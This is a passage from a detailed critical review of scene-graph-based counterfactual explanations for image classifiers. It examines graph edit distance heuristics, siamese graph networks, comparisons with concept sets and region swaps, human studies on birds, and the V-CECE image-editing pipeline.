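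The program then selects one entry from each row and each column so that their sum is as small as possible. This takes only polynomial time, and many exact and approximate algorithms solve the same kind of problem as one of their steps, according to *New Techniques for Graph Edit Distance Computation* (2019). Dimitriou uses the Volgenant-Jonker algorithm, whose running time grows at most with the cube of the number of nodes. The selected entries determine what happens to each node, and the program works out the edge edits from that.

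The motorbikes show what can go wrong. With unit edge costs, these are the entries for the four possible pairings:

| | Scene 2: in the store, no rider | Scene 2: on the road, with rider |
|---|---|---|
| Scene 1: in the store, with rider | 1 (delete "riding") | 1 ("in" becomes "on") |
| Scene 1: on the road, no rider | 1 ("on" becomes "in") | 1 (insert "riding") |

The other nodes can keep their places without adding to the total, so both ways of pairing the motorbikes total 2 in the table. The true totals are 2 for one and 4 for the other. In the table, the change from "in" to "on" counts only as a relabelling, but the edge also has to move from the store to the road. The total the heuristic returns depends on how the program breaks the tie.

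Either answer is still a list of edits that turns the first graph into the second, so the distance computed from it can be larger than the true distance but not smaller.

Dimitriou compared the heuristic with the exact distance on a sample of pairs from her 500 Visual Genome graphs. The two differed by 5 or more for 16% of the pairs and by 20 or more for 1.5%, with an average distance of about 170. She considers the approximation good enough. An error of 5 is small next to 170, but an explanation depends on the gaps between the nearest few images, which can also be small. For the herd of sheep, the second and third images were only 7 apart. She chose these graphs for being small and densely connected, and larger graphs may well produce larger errors.

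The group's later papers treat a heuristic of this kind as the ground truth. In *Structure Your Data*, Dimitriou and colleagues use the version from Fankhauser, Riesen and Bunke's *Speeding up Graph Edit Distance Computation through Fast Bipartite Matching* (2011). So when they call an explanation minimal, they mean it is close to the minimum among a few hundred images, according to the heuristic.

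Even when the smallest edit is found correctly, it may not look smallest to a person. For a picture of a boy brushing his teeth, the heuristic ranked boats and stretches of water as the nearest images. The dataset contained pictures of toothbrushes, but their annotators had recorded details such as bristles and toothpaste residue, and each extra node increases the edits needed to match a graph. The dataset also contains two different photographs with identical scene graphs. The distance between them is 0, so if a classifier gave them different labels, the explanation would contain no edits.

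### A network that learns the distances

With 500 images there are 124,750 pairs, and computing the distance for all of them takes hours even with the heuristic. Dimitriou and colleagues therefore train a siamese network, which processes both graphs of a pair with the same weights and turns each into a list of numbers called an embedding. Similar graphs should end up with similar embeddings. The method in *Structure Your Data* has these steps:

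1. Compute the heuristic distance for a random sample of the pairs.
2. Represent each node by the GloVe vector of its label. GloVe is a collection of word vectors in which words that occur in similar contexts have similar vectors.
3. Pass each graph through one graph-convolution layer, which combines every node's vector with those of its neighbours.
4. Average the resulting node vectors to get one embedding of 2,048 numbers for the graph.
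5. Adjust the weights of the layer until the distances between embeddings match the heuristic distances.
6. For a query image, rank the other images by the similarity of their embeddings and take the highest one that has a different label.
7. Compute the edits between the query graph and the graph of that image.

The first step takes many distance computations but happens only once. After training, each explanation requires one distance computation, in the last step, instead of 499.

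Dimitriou and colleagues write the embedding of a graph with n nodes as

h = (1/n) Σᵢ (uᵢ + Σⱼ uⱼ),

where uᵢ is the vector of node i and the inner sum is over its neighbours. The formula leaves out the learned weights. The training loss is the average of

(‖h₁ − h₂‖² − GED(G₁, G₂))²

over the sampled pairs. The printed version lacks the outer square, which must be a slip, because the network could then minimise the loss by giving all graphs the same embedding. Dimitriou's thesis uses the mean squared error.

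The GloVe word vectors worked better than she expected. Since the edit costs come from WordNet, she also tried vectors that another team had trained on WordNet distances. With these vectors and 2,000 training pairs, 21% of the graph-convolution network's ten nearest images were also among the heuristic's ten nearest, compared with 24% for GloVe. She suggests that the GloVe vectors are of higher quality.

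Neither the formula nor the description of the inputs includes the edge labels, so the network as described takes into account which objects are related but not how. The highway and roadside scenes from the start have the same objects, connected in the same pairs, so they would get identical embeddings. The network could not rank one above the other for any query, even though the person is standing in front of the car in one scene and beside it in the other. The relation labels do affect the training distances and the final list of edits, but the program computes that list after the network has chosen the image.

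The motorbikes cause a similar problem. In the formula, each node's vector counts once for the node itself and once for each of its edges. The two motorbikes have the same vector and together have three edges in both scenes, so the two embeddings are equal. In practice, the network may separate the scenes, because the version in Dimitriou's thesis applies a nonlinear function to each node's vector before averaging. But no such function can recover the relation labels, because they are not in the input.

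The training loss fits the straight-line distance between embeddings, but the ranking uses cosine similarity, which depends only on their directions. For a query at (1, 0), a candidate at (1, 1) is nearer than one at (3, 0), at a distance of 1 instead of 2. But the candidate at (3, 0) has the higher cosine similarity because it lies in the same direction as the query. Cosine similarity could therefore rank the images in the wrong order even if the training worked perfectly.

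### How often the network finds the nearest image

Dimitriou and colleagues tested the network on two sets of 500 graphs from Visual Genome. They chose the dense set for its many relations, and its graphs average 7.3 nodes and 9.0 edges. Graphs in the random set average 14.6 nodes, 3.4 of which have no edges, and 8.8 edges. For each set, they trained the network on 70,000 pairs. A classifier trained on the Places collection supplied the labels.

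The network's first choice matched the heuristic's choice of nearest image with a different label for 25% of the queries in the dense set and 21% in the random set. The heuristic's choice was among the network's first four for 49% and 42% of the queries, respectively. The first choice matched for 19% of the queries on both a set of bird graphs and GQA, a dataset related to Visual Genome, and for 17% on video frames with machine-generated graphs.

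These rates are far above chance, which is well under 1%. But the 70,000 training pairs are 56% of all pairs. (Dimitriou and colleagues write that they need distances for only N/2 pairs, but N must mean the number of pairs here, although it means the number of graphs elsewhere in the paper.) For each query, the program has therefore already computed the heuristic distance to more than half of the other images. If the sampled pairs are all different, the nearest image is among these for about 56% of the queries. A program that picked the nearest image from the stored training distances, without using the network, would therefore be right at least 56% of the time, more than twice as often as the network.

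More training pairs don't change this. Dimitriou and colleagues trained on up to 80% of the pairs and found no significant improvement beyond 70,000 pairs. But with the distances for 80% of the pairs stored, looking them up would succeed for about 80% of the queries.

The network is more useful when few distances are stored. In her thesis, Dimitriou used at most 10,000 pairs, or 8% of the total, so a lookup would rarely have found the nearest image. Her best network ranked the nearest image first for 15.4% of images. A trained network can also compute an embedding for a new image, which has no stored distances. However, the reported accuracy was measured on graphs in the training pairs, so it may be lower for new graphs.

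Missing the nearest image matters less if the chosen one is nearly as close. Dimitriou and colleagues repeated the experiment with slightly improved labels in *Graph Edits for Counterfactual Explanations*. They report an average distance of 105 between a query in the dense set and the network's first choice. They don't give the average for the heuristic's nearest images, so it is unclear how much of the 105 comes from the network's mistakes.

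The explanations are also long, and their edits replace much of the scene. For the dense set, explanations average 4.9 node edits and 10.3 edge edits, while the graphs average only 7.3 nodes and 9.0 edges. *Structure Your Data* gives a lower total of 12.1 edits, perhaps because it leaves out substitutions between identical concepts.

Part of the reason must be the small number of images. Dimitriou's thesis gives the example of a picture of a girl eating a pizza. Her dataset contained pictures of children and pictures of pizzas, but no other picture of a child with a pizza. The closest match was a picture of a bird eating from a plate, which two of her three networks didn't find.

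### Kernels and autoencoders

*Graph Edits for Counterfactual Explanations* mainly tested whether methods that don't need training distances could do the same job. Dimitriou and colleagues compared three families of methods on the two Visual Genome sets.

Graph kernels are formulas that measure how similar two graphs are, usually by counting the small structures they share. They need no training. The shortest-path kernel, for example, compares the shortest paths in the two graphs. The Weisfeiler-Lehman kernel repeatedly updates each node's label with the labels of its neighbours and then compares the resulting labels.

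A graph autoencoder uses one network to compress a graph into an embedding and a second to reconstruct the graph from it. It trains on single graphs rather than on pairs with known distances. The supervised networks were the siamese network described above, which uses a graph convolutional network (GCN), and two variants that instead use a graph attention network (GAT) and a graph isomorphism network (GIN).

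The table shows how often each method's first choice was the heuristic's nearest image, and the average distance from the query to that choice. It includes the most accurate kernels and autoencoders.

| Method | Nearest image found, dense | Nearest image found, random | Average distance, dense | Average distance, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised GCN | 24.8% | 20.0% | 105.2 | 159.4 |
| Supervised GAT | 16.4% | 17.6% | 108.6 | 159.3 |
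| Supervised GIN | 15.8% | 14.4% | 116.2 | 173.7 |
| Shortest-path kernel | 12.2% | 6.4% | 129.3 | 208.1 |
| Weisfeiler-Lehman kernel | 7.6% | 9.6% | 130.1 | 192.8 |
| Adversarial autoencoder with GIN | 10.6% | 8.4% | 128.9 | 198.7 |
| Adversarial autoencoder with GCN | 7.6% | 9.4% | 132.3 | 198.5 |

The 13.9% listed for another autoencoder on the dense set almost certainly comes from mixed-up columns in its row. The paper reports two versions of precision that must match for the first choice. They match in every other row, but in this one the second version is 6.8%.

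The supervised networks did best, as expected, since they trained on the heuristic's distances. The best autoencoders did no better than the best kernels, which need no training. The GCN and the GAT differ more in accuracy than in average distance. On the random set, the GAT found the nearest image less often than the GCN, but its choices were just as close on average, so many of its wrong choices must have been nearly as close as the nearest image.

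The GIN was less accurate than the GCN, although in theory it can distinguish more graphs. Dimitriou and colleagues give the plausible explanation that the scene graphs are small and a node's immediate neighbourhood carries most of the information. They also write that a GIN doesn't include node features when it combines neighbours, but this is wrong for the standard GIN, which adds up the neighbours' features. The thesis suggests another reason. GINs improved with more layers and GCNs did best with one, but the later experiments used one layer for all three.

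The number of edits can be a poor guide to the edit distance. On the dense set, one autoencoder's explanations averaged 15.6 edits and the supervised GCN's averaged 15.3, but the autoencoder's average distance was 130 and the GCN's was 105, because the autoencoder replaced concepts with less similar ones. On the random set, another autoencoder's explanations had the fewest edits, averaging 23.4 with a distance of 198, while the GCN's averaged 24.2 with a distance of 159. The better method therefore depends on whether a user wants fewer edits or a smaller change in meaning.

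For example, given a picture of a dog with a teddy bear wearing a bow, the supervised GCN retrieved a dog with another toy. The autoencoder retrieved a teddy bear with a bow but no dog. The kernel retrieved a train, whose graph had a similar star shape, with several nodes around one centre.

*Graph Edit Distance with General Costs* (2024) presents a more detailed way to estimate the distance. Its network, GraphEdX, learns to align the nodes and edges of two graphs and takes into account which pairs of nodes have no edge between them. GraphEdX predicted distances more accurately than earlier methods and heuristics on several datasets and with various edit costs. It could suit counterfactual explanations well because an alignment of the nodes also determines a list of edits, which two separate embeddings do not. But aligning every pair of graphs is likely to take longer than comparing stored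 embeddings.

### Running times

Dimitriou and colleagues give the following running times in *Structure Your Data*. The bird set has 422 graphs with an average of 28.5 nodes.

| Dataset | Heuristic distance for all pairs | Training the network | Embedding and retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 3.9 hours | 3.3 hours | 0.09 seconds |
| Random | 5.2 hours | 4.5 hours | 0.13 seconds |
| Birds | 12.8 hours | 9.1 hours | 0.09 seconds |

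The paper concludes that the network greatly reduces computing time, but it doesn't make clear whether the training times include computing the training distances. If they do, the network saves about half an hour on the dense set and almost four hours on the birds. If they don't, computing 56% of the distances for the dense set would add about 2.2 hours to the 3.3 hours of training, for a total of 5.5 hours, which is longer than computing every distance. The networks also ran on a graphics processor, while the heuristic ran on an ordinary one.

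In either case, the network is compared with the heuristic, not with the exact distance. The heuristic takes 3.9 hours to produce the full ranking for all 500 images, and looking up an explanation in that ranking is then as fast as retrieving one with the network. The network takes most of that time to train, and its choice of image differs from the heuristic's for three queries out of four.

The autoencoders have a clearer advantage in training time. According to *Graph Edits for Counterfactual Explanations*, they train in less than two minutes, while the supervised networks take about three hours. The autoencoders' training time also grows with the number of images, whereas the number of distances grows with the square of that number.

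None of this is necessary for a single explanation. The heuristic takes about 0.11 seconds per pair on the dense set, so comparing a new image with all 500 takes about a minute. With 100,000 images and graphs of the same size, it would take about three hours, and a network that narrows down the candidates would be much more useful.

Dimitriou and colleagues compute the edits only for the image the network ranks first. If they computed the heuristic distance to each of its top four images and kept the nearest, they would find the image nearest by that distance for 49% of the dense queries instead of 25%. This would add less than half a second per query.

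## Do scene-graph edits explain better than concept edits in direct comparisons?

The main direct comparison is in *Structure Your Data* (2024), where Dimitriou and colleagues tested their graph network against two earlier methods on photographs of birds and of everyday scenes. These were the concept-set method of Dervakos and colleagues, also from the Athens group, and the region-swapping method from *Making Heads or Tails*, by a team at Meta. The graph network did clearly better on birds, where the graphs contain no relations between separate objects. It did about as well as the concept-set method on everyday scenes, where the graphs include such relations.

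The concept sets in both tests contained no relations, because Dervakos and colleagues had used role roll-up only in their experiment on pedestrians and drivers. The tests therefore compare graphs with lists of concepts alone, which should have made any effect of relations easiest to see.

### How region swapping works

Region swapping needs a query image and at least one "distractor", an image of the target class. The classifier's lower layers turn each image into a 7 × 7 grid of cells, each a list of numbers describing roughly one part of the picture. The program replaces one cell of the query's grid with one cell of the distractor's grid, and the upper layers classify the result. Each grid has 49 cells, so there are 2,401 possible swaps per distractor. The program keeps the swap that raises the probability of the target class the most, and repeats this until the label changes.

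The original version, by Goyal and colleagues (2019), often exchanged unrelated parts, such as a wing for a head. Vandenhende and colleagues therefore added a second network, trained without labels, to estimate whether two cells show the same part. If uᵢ is this network's vector for cell i of the query and vⱼ its vector for cell j of the distractor, the estimate is

m(i, j) = exp(uᵢ·vⱼ/τ) / Σₖ exp(uᵢ·vₖ/τ),

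where the sum is over all the distractor's cells and τ = 0.1 determines how strongly the formula favours the best match. The program then looks for the swap that solves

maximise log p(i, j) + 0.4 log m(i, j),

where p(i, j) is the classifier's probability for the target class after the swap. It can also take cells from several distractors, and to save time it considers only the 10% of pairs that match best. With a VGG-16 classifier on the bird dataset CUB, the share of swaps that joined the same body part rose from 8.3% to 35.3%, and the average number of swaps fell from 5.5 to 3.9.

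The resulting explanation marks a few regions that change the label when swapped. This effect is checked using the classifier's own upper layers, whereas nothing checks the individual edits in a concept or graph explanation. But the regions have no names, so a user has to work out whether the colour, pattern or shape of a wing mattered. Vandenhende and colleagues tried to solve this by naming the most important attribute of the swapped part. In 74.5% of the explanations, the two species really do differ in that attribute.

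### Birds

CUB has no scene graphs, so Dimitriou and colleagues built them from the annotated attributes. A central node for the bird has "has" edges to its parts, and each part has edges to its attributes, with labels such as "colour" and "shape". The graphs average 28.52 nodes and 27.52 edges, a difference of one, as one would expect of trees with a single bird at the root. They include attributes, such as a wing being black, but no relations between separate objects, such as "riding" or "in front of".

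For each query, the target class was the species that the ResNet-50 classifier most often confused with the query's species. The table gives the average number of edits and the average graph edit distance between the query and the photograph each method chose.

| Method | Node edits | Edge edits | Total edits | Graph edit distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Region swaps | 8.43 | 4.70 | 13.13 | 257.20 |
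| Concept sets | 8.07 | 3.66 | 11.73 | 263.80 |
| Graph network | 6.16 | 4.34 | 10.5 | 211.69 |

The figures for region swaps are a poor measure of explanation quality. *Making Heads or Tails* draws distractors at random from the target class and searches them for useful cells, so it does not favor photographs that resemble the query overall. With a ResNet-50 on CUB, its explanations averaged 3.2 swapped cells, but the 13.13 edits also cover everything else that differs between the two birds.

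Dimitriou and colleagues see the short explanations as a weakness. In one of their examples, the region-swapping method implies that adding a striped pattern to a grey catbird's wing is enough to turn it into a mockingbird. They listed the attribute pairs the edited bird would have and found several that no mockingbird in the dataset has, such as a ring around the eye together with a grey breast. This is a good objection if the explanation is supposed to describe a possible bird, but a weaker one if a user wants to know what the classifier responds to, because a classifier may well need only the stripes. A complete list of ten edits doesn't tell the user which ones mattered.

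The comparison with concept sets is fairer, since both methods choose whole photographs by their similarity to the query. The graph network's explanations are about 10% shorter than those from concept sets, and their distance is about 20% lower. The reduction comes entirely from node edits, because the network's choices need slightly more edge edits.

A likely reason is that graphs keep each attribute with its part. Dimitriou and colleagues describe the concept sets as flat and unstructured. In a flat set, a bird with a black wing and a white belly has the same description as a bird with a white wing and a black belly. Graphs avoid this confusion, but a separate list of attributes for each part would too, and the concept-set method also allows such lists. The result on birds therefore supports keeping attributes with their parts, but it is hardly any evidence that relations between objects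 improve explanations.

Some of the difference is harder to explain. The concept sets found the bird nearest by graph edit distance for only 2% of the queries, compared with 19% for the graph network. CUB's validation set has about 29 photographs per species, so if each method was choosing within one species, a random choice would have been right about 3% of the time, slightly more often than the concept sets were. Dimitriou and colleagues also fault the concept sets for retrieving a photograph with a second bird in it. But a tree with one bird at its root has no node for a second bird, so the graph network could have avoided such a photograph only by chance.

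### Everyday scenes

Visual Genome is a better test because its graphs do contain relations between objects. Dimitriou and colleagues used their dense and random sets of graphs, with labels from the Places classifier. The last row of the table shows how often each method chose the image nearest by graph edit distance.

| | Dense: concept sets | Dense: graph network | Random: concept sets | Random: graph network |
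|---|---|---|---|---|
| Node edits | 4.91 | 4.95 | 12.15 | 12.18 |
| Edge edits | 7.29 | 7.15 | 7.52 | 7.54 |
| Total edits | 12.2 | 12.11 | 19.67 | 19.72 |
| Nearest image found | 25% | 25% | 20% | 21% |

Compared with the concept sets, the graph network needs about one fewer edit for every eleven explanations on the dense set and slightly more edits on the random set.

The two methods chose the same photograph for 75% of the queries in the dense set and 73% in the random set. When they disagreed, the graph network's choice was nearer on average, at 122 versus 129 in the dense set and 181 versus 187 in the random set. Averaged over all queries, its choices were less than 2 units nearer.

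In some of the cases where the two methods disagree, the graph network looks clearly better. For a picture of a surfer riding a board, it retrieved a man on a board, while the concept sets retrieved a man who was essentially holding one. For a pizza with toppings, it retrieved another pizza, while the concept sets retrieved a picture with similar ingredients. But these are only a few examples, and the averages show that such improvements were either rare or small.

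Relations may still have a considerable effect on graph edit distance. The concept sets, which ignore relations, missed the nearest image for three queries out of four, and relations may explain many of those misses. But the graph network missed it just as often. On the dense set, it agreed with the concept sets for 75% of the queries and with graph edit distance, which it was supposed to learn, for only 25%.

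This is less surprising given that the network never receives the relation labels. The test is therefore closer to comparing two concept searches than to comparing concepts with relations. Dimitriou and colleagues had already computed the heuristic distance for all pairs to grade the methods. Showing people the counterfactuals selected by this distance next to those selected using concept sets would have tested more directly what relations add.

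Relations were also of little use for telling the scene labels apart. In an earlier experiment with a Places classifier, Dervakos and colleagues observed that concepts alone, such as a bed or a dog, could express most of the features that separated the classes.

When both methods choose the same photograph, the scene graph still adds relation edits to the explanation. In the dense set, about 7 of the 12 edits are edge edits, which a list of concepts would omit. These edits describe more fully how the two pictures differ. However, the photograph and its label are the same with or without them, so the classifier's output is no evidence that any of them matter.

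### Scoring by graph edit distance

All the numbers in the two tables, including the edit counts, depend on the graph edit distance computation. The graph network was trained on these distances and the other two methods never used them, so a good score for the network mainly shows that its training worked. If Dimitriou and colleagues had scored the methods by the distance between concept sets, the concept-set method would have found the nearest image every time, because it picks the image with the smallest such distance.

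Dimitriou and colleagues defend the measure because it compares meanings rather than pixels, is deterministic, and can grade methods that use quite different units, such as regions and concepts. They also consider it complete because graphs record both objects and relations. They write that the research community already accepts the measure, and they cite *Choose your Data Wisely* as motivation. That paper does treat exact graph edit distance as the ideal that its concept sets approximate, but three of its four authors also worked on *Structure Your Data*, so this isn't independent support.

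Chaidos, Dimitriou and colleagues (2025) from the same group repeat the argument for image retrieval in *SCENIR*. They call the distance a "deterministic and robust ground truth measure" and prefer it to comparisons of captions, which they consider inconsistent. The argument is stronger for retrieval, since the aim is to find similar scenes. Their network is also unsupervised, which avoids the problem of training on the score.

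The defence is less convincing for explanations. A deterministic measure can still be wrong. Calling the measure complete assumes that relations belong in the explanation of a particular classifier's decision, which is what the comparison should test. The distance can't test this because it doesn't depend on the classifier.

The network was trained on the score, which makes its lead on birds less impressive. This advantage also makes the tie on Visual Genome more informative, because the network still couldn't beat a method that ignores relations.

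### Which pictures people preferred

Human judgments are a useful check because they don't depend on graph edit distance. Dimitriou and colleagues recruited 33 unpaid software engineering students, aged 19 to 25, who knew nothing about bird species. The students saw a bird and two counterfactual photographs in random order, one from the graph network and one from a rival method. They could choose either photograph or answer "can't tell".

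| Rival method | Preferred graph network | Preferred rival | Can't tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept sets | 48.86% | 19.32% | 31.82% |
| Region swaps | 48.42% | 26.27% | 25.31% |

Dimitriou and colleagues report p-values of 0.003 for the comparison with concept sets and about 0.0000001 for the comparison with region swaps. The percentages in the first row fit 43, 17 and 28 answers out of 88, and testing whether these counts could come from three equally popular options gives the reported 0.003. This test treats "can't tell" as a preference, which it isn't, but 43 against 17 would also be unlikely if the students had no preference. More importantly, each student could judge as many samples as they liked. If a few students gave most of the 88 answers, the answers aren't independent and the p-values are too low.

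The survey extended the one by Dervakos and colleagues. If the question stayed the same, the new survey also measured how similar the birds looked, not how well the edits explained the classifier's decision.

The margins in the two surveys are also inconsistent. Among the answers that expressed a preference, the graph network beat region swaps 65% of the time. In the earlier survey, with the same type of classifier, the concept sets had beaten region swaps 70% of the time. One would expect the graph network to have the larger lead over region swaps, because it beat the concept sets in 72% of such answers. The share of "can't tell" answers was twice as high in the earlier survey, so the samples or the evaluators may have differed, and small differences between the percentages are weak evidence.

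Both surveys used only images of birds. No comparable survey collected human judgments on the Visual Genome scenes, the dataset where relations could have made a difference.

### Learning to tell birds apart

In a second study, Dimitriou and colleagues tested whether their explanations could teach people to recognise species. The students first saw unlabelled test photographs of two species, "class A" and "class B", and were expected to answer "I don't know". They then studied examples with explanations and classified the same photographs again without help.

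During the learning stage, 17 students saw pairs of bird photographs together with their scene graphs. Colours in the graphs marked which nodes to add, delete or substitute to get from class A to class B. Another 16 students saw only the graphs and had to imagine what the birds looked like. The first group classified 93.88% of the test photographs correctly and the second group 89.28%.

The second result is impressive because the students could recognise the species from descriptions of beaks and feathers, though they had never seen a labelled example of either bird. It shows that the edits are understandable and name real differences between the species.

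Dimitriou and colleagues also conclude that their explanations teach better than region swaps, for which they cite an accuracy of 82.1%. This figure comes from *Making Heads or Tails*, whose study differed in almost every respect:

| | Region swaps | Graph edits |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 25 paid crowd workers | 33 student volunteers |
| Classifier | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 |
| Learning material | One region per photograph, the rest blurred | Whole graphs, with or without whole photographs |
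| Tasks | 155 pairs of species, with workers moving on to new pairs | One sample per student |

Any of these differences could account for a gap of 7 or 12 percentage points. For instance, if the students' pairs of species were easier to tell apart, the students would have scored higher with any kind of explanation. They also had more to learn from. Even the students without photographs had a description of the whole bird, while a worker might see only a patch of wing.

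The 82.1% for region swaps isn't neutral either, because Vandenhende and colleagues selected the pairs of photographs to show their method's advantage. With random pairs, the accuracy was 80.5%, compared with 76.7% for the original region swaps of Goyal and colleagues. That comparison is much better evidence, because each method used the same species, photographs and classifier.

A similar comparison for graphs would need a group of students who learned from concept edits alone, which Dimitriou and colleagues did not have. In their example of two species of auklet, the main edits replace a "specialized" beak shape with a cone. A list of concepts for each part could convey this change just as well, so the study can't show that the graph helped.

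Learning about birds is also different from learning about a classifier. According to *Making Heads or Tails*, a ResNet-50 is right about 82% of the time on CUB, so someone who learned the two species from a field guide would agree with it on most photographs without knowing how it works. Its mistakes are the informative cases. Suppose it recognised one species by the sea in the background. A student who had learned the correct beak shapes would do well on the test but would fail to predict the classifier's output for a bird of that species photographed on land. A test of whether people understand the classifier would have to ask them to predict its output, including on photographs it gets wrong.

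Dimitriou and colleagues come close to this point when they explain why they didn't repeat the study on Visual Genome. They argue that people already know what kitchens and bedrooms look like, so they have nothing to learn. They imagine a set of photographs in which the bedrooms have televisions and the kitchens don't. A classifier trained on these photographs would rely on the televisions, and many of the edits in its explanations would add one. But people would ignore the televisions and use their common sense, so Dimitriou and colleagues conclude that the explanation would be of no value to them. Yet a user who knows what a bedroom is, but doesn't know that the classifier relies on televisions, seems to be exactly the user who needs the explanation. It looks worthless only because participants are asked to name the right room instead of predicting the classifier's answer.

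### Pedestrians and drivers

The clearest case for relation edits comes from an experiment that Dimitriou and colleagues adopted from Dervakos and colleagues. It uses photographs of people either riding bicycles and motorbikes or standing near parked ones.

Dimitriou and colleagues ran a scene graph generator on these photographs and counted the graph edits that turn pedestrians into drivers. Frequent insertions included (man, on, bike) and (helmet, on, head), and a frequent deletion was (seat, on, bike), since a rider covers the seat. When they counted relations without their objects, "riding" was a common insertion. When they counted concepts without relations, the results made little sense. For example, the insertions included "wheel", although parked bicycles have wheels too.

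The researchers then repeated the experiment with graphs from a different source: one program captioned each photograph, and another turned the caption into a graph. These graphs were much smaller, averaging 3.2 nodes and 1.8 edges compared with 9.7 and 9.4 for the original graphs, but the most common edits were similar. This makes it less likely that the result is specific to one graph generator.

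The experiment shows that a list of concepts can miss the difference between two classes and that relation edits can recover it. But it doesn't show that graphs are better than role roll-up, which had already identified riding a wheeled vehicle as the most important addition. Dimitriou and colleagues argue that roll-up could fail in harder cases, such as the person on a motorbike in a store, but that case was an illustration, not one of their results.

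More importantly, the labels still came from the people who had sorted the photographs by hand, whom Dimitriou and colleagues call a "non-neural classifier". A neural network trained on the same photographs might rely on helmets, motion blur or roads. The graphs would be the same, and if the network sorted the photographs correctly, so would the list of edits, so the explanation would still point to riding.

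At the other extreme, the graphs for the COVID-19 cough classifier only connect each person to their symptoms and characteristics. Dimitriou and colleagues found the same gender bias that Dervakos and colleagues had found, and they say the graphs led to no new findings, because the connections are trivial.

### Comparisons from outside the group

The Athens group ran all of these tests of scene-graph edits and also developed the concept-set method used as the main comparison. *Semantic Prioritization in Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (Zhang, Yin and Lee, 2025), from Korea University, compares concept sets with region swaps on photographs of birds and dogs, but it doesn't include scene graphs.

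Concept sets don't swap regions. Zhang and colleagues describe their strength as finding the best distractor, so they presumably used concepts to choose the photograph and then swapped cells in the usual way. These are the results for birds with a ResNet-50, where "same part" is the share of swaps that join the same body part:

| Method | Same part | Swaps until the label changes |
|---|---|---|
| Original region swaps | 6.8% | 3.5 |
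| Concept sets | 15.9% | 3.4 |
| Region swaps with part matching | 30.2% | 3.2 |
| New method by Zhang and colleagues | 29.1% | 3.0 |

The concept sets did worse than the region swaps of Vandenhende and colleagues, the reverse of the Athens group's results. But the measure also changed. This comparison measured how well the swaps matched body parts, which Vandenhende and colleagues designed their method to do, just as the graph network was trained to imitate graph edit distance. On dogs, the concept sets matched fewer parts but needed fewer swaps, 4.4 compared with 4.8.

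This isn't a full replication either, because the figures for region swaps with part matching are identical to those in *Making Heads or Tails*, and Zhang and colleagues probably copied them. The concept-set results are new. They suggest that choosing a photograph with similar concepts more than doubles the share of swaps that make sense, but hardly affects how many swaps are needed to change the classifier's prediction.

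The same procedure could test scene graphs. If a photograph with similar relations needed fewer swaps than one with similar concepts, the classifier's behavior would be evidence that relations help to find a better counterfactual. *U-CECE* (Dimitriou et al., 2026) lets users choose between concept sets and full graphs according to their data and available computing power, and describes graphs as more faithful. Graphs record more of what is in a picture, but the comparisons so far don't establish that they come closer to what the classifier uses.

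## What happens when the edits are carried out on the image?

The edits listed with a retrieved counterfactual turn the query image's graph into the graph of another photograph. The classifier has labelled both photographs, but not the query image with the edits applied. Dervakos and colleagues begin *Choose your Data Wisely* with the usual definition of a counterfactual explanation, which requires the edits to change the model's output when applied to the original sample. By that definition, a retrieved counterfactual is only a proposed explanation until someone applies the edits to the query image and checks that the classifier's output changes.

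V-CECE (Spanos et al., NeurIPS 2025), from the Athens group, carries out the edits on the query image and gives the edited image to the classifier. It edits only concepts, so it can't test whether a relation matters.

### How V-CECE edits a picture

V-CECE needs no training and no access to the classifier's internals. It works in a loop:

1. Find the image with a different label whose concepts are closest to those of the query image, and compute the edits between the two by bipartite matching.
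2. Choose one of the edits.
3. Locate the area to change. GroundingDINO, a detector that searches for objects by name, draws a box, and a segmentation model called SAM outlines the object. The program adds a margin of 35 pixels around the box.
4. Repaint that area with Stable Diffusion v1.5 Inpainting. This is a diffusion model, an image generator that gradually turns random noise into a picture, here guided by a short text.
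5. Give the new picture to the classifier. If the label has changed, stop. Otherwise, go back to step 2 with the edited picture.

Spanos and colleagues compare three rules for the second step. Under the local rule, the vision-language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet chooses the next edit from those remaining, based on the current picture. The global rule ranks edits by how often the matching produces them across all images of the original class and applies them in that order. The combined rule applies only the edits produced for the query image, in the global order.

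Claude also helps keep the pictures sensible. When an object has to be removed, Claude names what is probably behind it, such as a wall. When an object has to be added, Claude names something for it to appear in front of. The instructions for the local rule give an example in which a couch and a lamp have to be removed and a bed, a curtain and a blanket added. Replacing the couch with the bed is a good step, but putting the blanket on the couch isn't, because the couch will have to be removed later.

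The same instructions let Claude pair any object on the removal list with any object on the addition list. The matching had already produced the pairs with the lowest total cost, so Claude can undo this part of the optimisation. The instructions also forbid words such as "over", "next to" and "above". Every new object therefore goes in front of something else, a relation that never appears among the edits.

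### Does making every edit guarantee a new label?

Carrying out all the edits produces a picture with the same list of objects as the retrieved photograph, but not the photograph itself. The photograph has a different label, but the edited picture may not, even though Spanos and colleagues say of the edits that "if all are applied, the predicted class is guaranteed to change". For example, if the annotations of a bedroom and a hospital ward differ only by a chair, adding a chair to the bedroom makes the lists match, but the picture still shows a bedroom.

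The guarantee would hold for a classifier whose output depended only on the annotated concepts. Spanos and colleagues can't assume that a classifier works this way, because they set out to test whether it does.

The paper's own results also contradict the guarantee. The program stops when the label changes or when it runs out of edits. With a DenseNet classifier on driving scenes, it changed the label for 88.9% of images under the local rule and 84.8% under the combined rule. For the other 11% to 15%, it presumably made every edit and the label stayed the same. The image generator may have carried out some edits badly, but even a perfect generator would have to set the size, position and lighting of each object, and the list of concepts doesn't specify them.

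The order of the edits also matters. With another network, ConvNeXt, the success rate was 95.4% under the local rule and 82.1% under the combined rule, although both rules start from the same list of edits for each image. Neither rate is 100%, so the complete list is not always enough.

Spanos and colleagues acknowledge that part of the list of edits may be enough to change the label, and they approximate the smallest such part by stopping when the label first changes. On the project's web page, however, they write that they find the "active minimal edit set". Stopping early leaves out unnecessary edits at the end of the list but keeps any at the start. If the label changes after six edits, there are 62 smaller combinations of those edits, and the program has tried only five. The sixth edit might have been enough by itself. Undoing the earlier edits one at a time and querying the classifier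 again would be an easy way to check whether each was needed.

### Driving scenes

The main experiment uses BDD100K, a dataset of street scenes photographed from cars. The classifier decides whether the car should stop or move. Spanos and colleagues tested three convolutional networks (DenseNet-121, ConvNeXt and EfficientNet), the transformer Swin, and three versions of Claude that have since been superseded: Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024), Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025). Each Claude model classified every picture seven times, and the majority answer counted.

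| Classifier | Success, local | Success, global | Success, combined | Average edits, lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet | 88.9% | 85.8% | 84.8% | 4.77–5.37 |
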